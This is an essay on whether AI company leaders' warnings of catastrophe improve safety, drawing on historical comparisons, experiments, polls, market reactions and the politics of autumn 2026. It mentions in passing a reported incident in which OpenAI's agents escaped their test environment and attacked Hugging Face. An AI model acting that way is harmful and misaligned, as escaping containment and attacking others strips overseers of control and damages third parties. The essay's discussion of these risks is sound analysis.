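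The geneticists could stop together because most of them depended on the same funder and none had customers waiting. AI companies have investors, customers and rivals. The CFC industry is a closer comparison, and its history supports Amodei's claim that companies need common rules. When the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans and most of Europe did not, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol only after officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage. But DuPont could sell its customers a substitute, and AI companies have no safer product that does everything a frontier model does. The controllable, specialized AI that Tegmark proposes might do some of those things.

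Governments agreed to limit CFCs partly because no army needed them to win a war. They failed to agree on limits for atomic weapons, which AI resembles more in military value. Franck and colleagues suggested accounting for every pound of uranium, and inspectors could try something similar with AI chips. Joy pointed out, however, that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely, and the same is true of a trained model. He also thought the problem was simpler in 1945 because nuclear technology divided fairly well into military and commercial uses. But an AI model that writes software for a bank may also help an army.

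Joy's hopeful example was America's decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to a treaty in 1972. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a huge weapons program, so the example supports relying on verification more than on trust.

DuPont could wait for evidence because ozone loss was gradual, measurable and mostly reversible. Waiting was still risky, since scientists had not predicted the hole that appeared over Antarctica. Superintelligence has not been built yet, and a company that waits for proof that it is dangerous may get that proof too late to stop.

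The geneticists' letter is a better model because the geneticists acted before anyone had shown harm. They named the experiments to defer and called for a meeting to decide what to do next. The 2023 pause letter on AI was similar, but few people at the leading AI laboratories signed it, whereas the geneticists were promising to stop their own experiments.

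## Whether frank warnings help or harm safety

The geneticists of 1974 backed their warning by stopping their own experiments. When an AI company leader warns of catastrophe but keeps building, the warning can improve safety only by changing what other people do. Those people include voters, officials, investors and rivals, who may respond to the same warning in different ways.

### How a warning could help

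Company leaders see models months before release and hear about incidents that never become public, so they can tell voters things that outsiders can't. They can also make restrictions easier for politicians to support, because a senator who wants to restrict a successful industry looks less hostile to progress if its leaders have asked for restrictions. Four days after Amodei called for pacing, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, as saying "We need to pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing, though he might have said so without Amodei.

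Warnings may also help rivals coordinate. Suppose a company gains 10 units if it and its rival both slow down, nothing if it slows alone, and 6 if it keeps racing, whatever the rival does. Slowing is the better choice only if the company thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to slow too. If a public warning from the rival raised that estimate from 50% to 70%, the company would slow down. But if the company could gain 12 by racing while the rival slowed, it would race even if it were certain the rival would slow, and only an enforced rule would help.

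Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for each version. Within days of Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). All three companies then released new flagship models in November.

Finally, a warning leaves a record. Critics can compare Altman's 2025 testimony with his 2023 testimony, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause drew attention because the pledge was on record. But the records didn't prevent either change, so embarrassment alone seems to be a weak restraint.

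### How a warning could do harm

A warning about AI's power can also attract money and competitors. OpenAI's founding is the best evidence, since fear of Google controlling the technology helped bring a new competitor into the field. The evidence from investors is weaker. Anthropic's share sale succeeded with a warning in the prospectus, but the company's revenue is enough to explain that success.

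Other critics worry about how the public will react to warnings. People may conclude that disaster is certain and effort pointless, or find the claim so far-fetched that they stop listening. AI safety may become one party's cause. Talk of extinction may also distract from harms that are already happening. *Nature* made that last argument in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". An essay in the science magazine Undark suggested that AI companies have a motive for such talk, because pointing to a hypothetical threat "requires far less sacrifice" from them than fixing present harms. That may be true of the companies, but it doesn't show that the public is distracted, which researchers have tested separately.

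### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

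The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted *P* values correct for the higher chance of a false positive when testing so many.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
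| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. All but one of the ratings of immediate harm also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. The one exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The simple average of the estimates from these two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would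 matter little even if it were real.

This is good evidence that a reader can worry about two things at once. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

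The few institutional examples on record suggest the opposite. The senators who questioned Altman in May 2023 spent most of their time on present harms, and large companies acknowledge discrimination in their documents far more often than misalignment. But nobody knows how those senators or companies would have behaved without the warnings.

### Fatalism and disbelief

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction are poor at getting people to act. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find which of 18 messages about AI would most motivate them to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk ranked last among six themes.

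The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike any they have experienced. They found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides involving chatbots.

The survey ranked messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. It did not measure fatalism. Some of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilize the public, so they are well placed to judge the practical problem but are not neutral.

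Polls give little sign of mass fatalism. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. People who thought nothing could help would have little reason to choose either. Outright disbelief was also a minority position in 2023, when 59% of the population agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more.

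### When the warning comes from a company leader

Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, not speeches by executives, who have to overcome public distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans also viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences.

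The closest evidence on how well leaders persuade the public comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The research firm ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced that argument with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the firm reported a sizable persuasive effect.

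The groups were small, and the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed the August script in other ways, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. The result is still plausible, because listeners who distrust Altman have no reason to accept his opinion but can judge an incident for themselves.

A randomized experiment would be better, and Zhang (2026) has published the data from one in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an invented social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments. They rated their trust in AI before and after. Zhang's description of the dataset gives the design but not the results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could miss a difference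 between two sources smaller than around 0.4 standard deviations.

A warning may still be useful when people distrust the company giving it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trust AI companies less are more likely to support slowing AI down. This is a correlation, but it suggests that leaders might increase support for regulation by giving people reasons to distrust AI companies, including their own. Amodei gave such reasons in his January essay.

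### Markets, polls and politics in autumn 2026

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3%, AMD's fell 4%, and those of the memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's, said SoftBank fell 10%.

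Economists estimate how much news moved a share price by subtracting the change expected from the wider market's movement. A Nasdaq index fund fell 0.5% that day. If Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the fund, the market accounts for one percentage point of its fall, and the other 2.3 points remain unexplained.

We can't attribute all of that remainder to Amodei's words. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, notes that Altman had also announced on Saturday that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That was bad news for SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, regardless of any safety concerns. Investors also saw an 85% chance of a rise in interest rates, and Coxon and Hubinger had published their warnings only days earlier. Even an estimate that isolated the effect of Amodei's words would measure expected profits rather than safety.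 It would show that investors thought companies might buy fewer chips, and Altman had already told them that pacing did not mean stopping.

The polls lack a good baseline. Common Dreams reported on 16 September that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans believed the AI leaders. By the end of the month, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But it is easier to say you are concerned than to agree with a prediction, so the higher figure does not show that concern rose.

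Public opinion of AI had also been worsening before September. Semafor reported a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, and in October 64% told AP-NORC the same. Their questions may differ, but the figures show no sign of a surge. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers changed little. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, describes a fast increase in worry.

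The evidence of political division is clearer. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A backlash should have lowered conservatives' concern by more than one point. The warnings may have failed to persuade them, as in the July focus groups. But conservatives had a Republican president who was friendly to the industry, so the leaders' words are only one possible cause of the gap.

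After that president's "hoax" remark and the voluntary White House accord in September, Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had changed how he spoke about the danger, but not by much which rules he would accept. Further incidents involving AI agents, talks with China or a midterm election could also have influenced him.

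No new federal AI law had followed by early December, but this is very weak evidence that leaders' warnings don't work, because Congress seldom passes a major law within 12 weeks, especially around an election. Suppose the chance of such a law in that period was 5% if warnings work and 1% if they don't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that warnings work should then lower that estimate to 49%.

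None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which helped cause Amodei's essay and also frightened investors, voters and lawmakers directly. The whole country was exposed to both in the same few months, so no similar group heard about only one of them. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving people the same text under different names, with and without a description of the attack.

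### Why the form of a warning matters

A probability given without explanation is the least useful kind of warning for listeners. Someone who hears "10%" can't check the figure or tell what would lower it, so they have to decide whether to trust the speaker, and three-quarters of Americans don't trust AI company leaders.

A leader's warning depends less on trust when it describes a specific mechanism. The focus groups learned from the story of the escaped agents what had happened and why it could happen again, and experts could look for the same fault in other systems. This works less well for biological weapons, because leaders have to keep the details vague.

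Company leaders may not need frightening arguments when they ask for laws. Engagious found that participants supported all six policies it tested, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Where the public already supports a measure, a leader's request for it matters mostly to officials.

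A warning backed by a sacrifice, such as starting a training run six weeks late, can do some good even if it convinces nobody, because the run is still delayed. The delay also gives rivals a better reason than a speech would to believe that the company will slow down if they do. None of the experiments above tested whether people trust a leader more after such a sacrifice. To limit the risk of falling behind, a company could announce the delay along with its conditions for extending it, such as a matching delay by its competitors.
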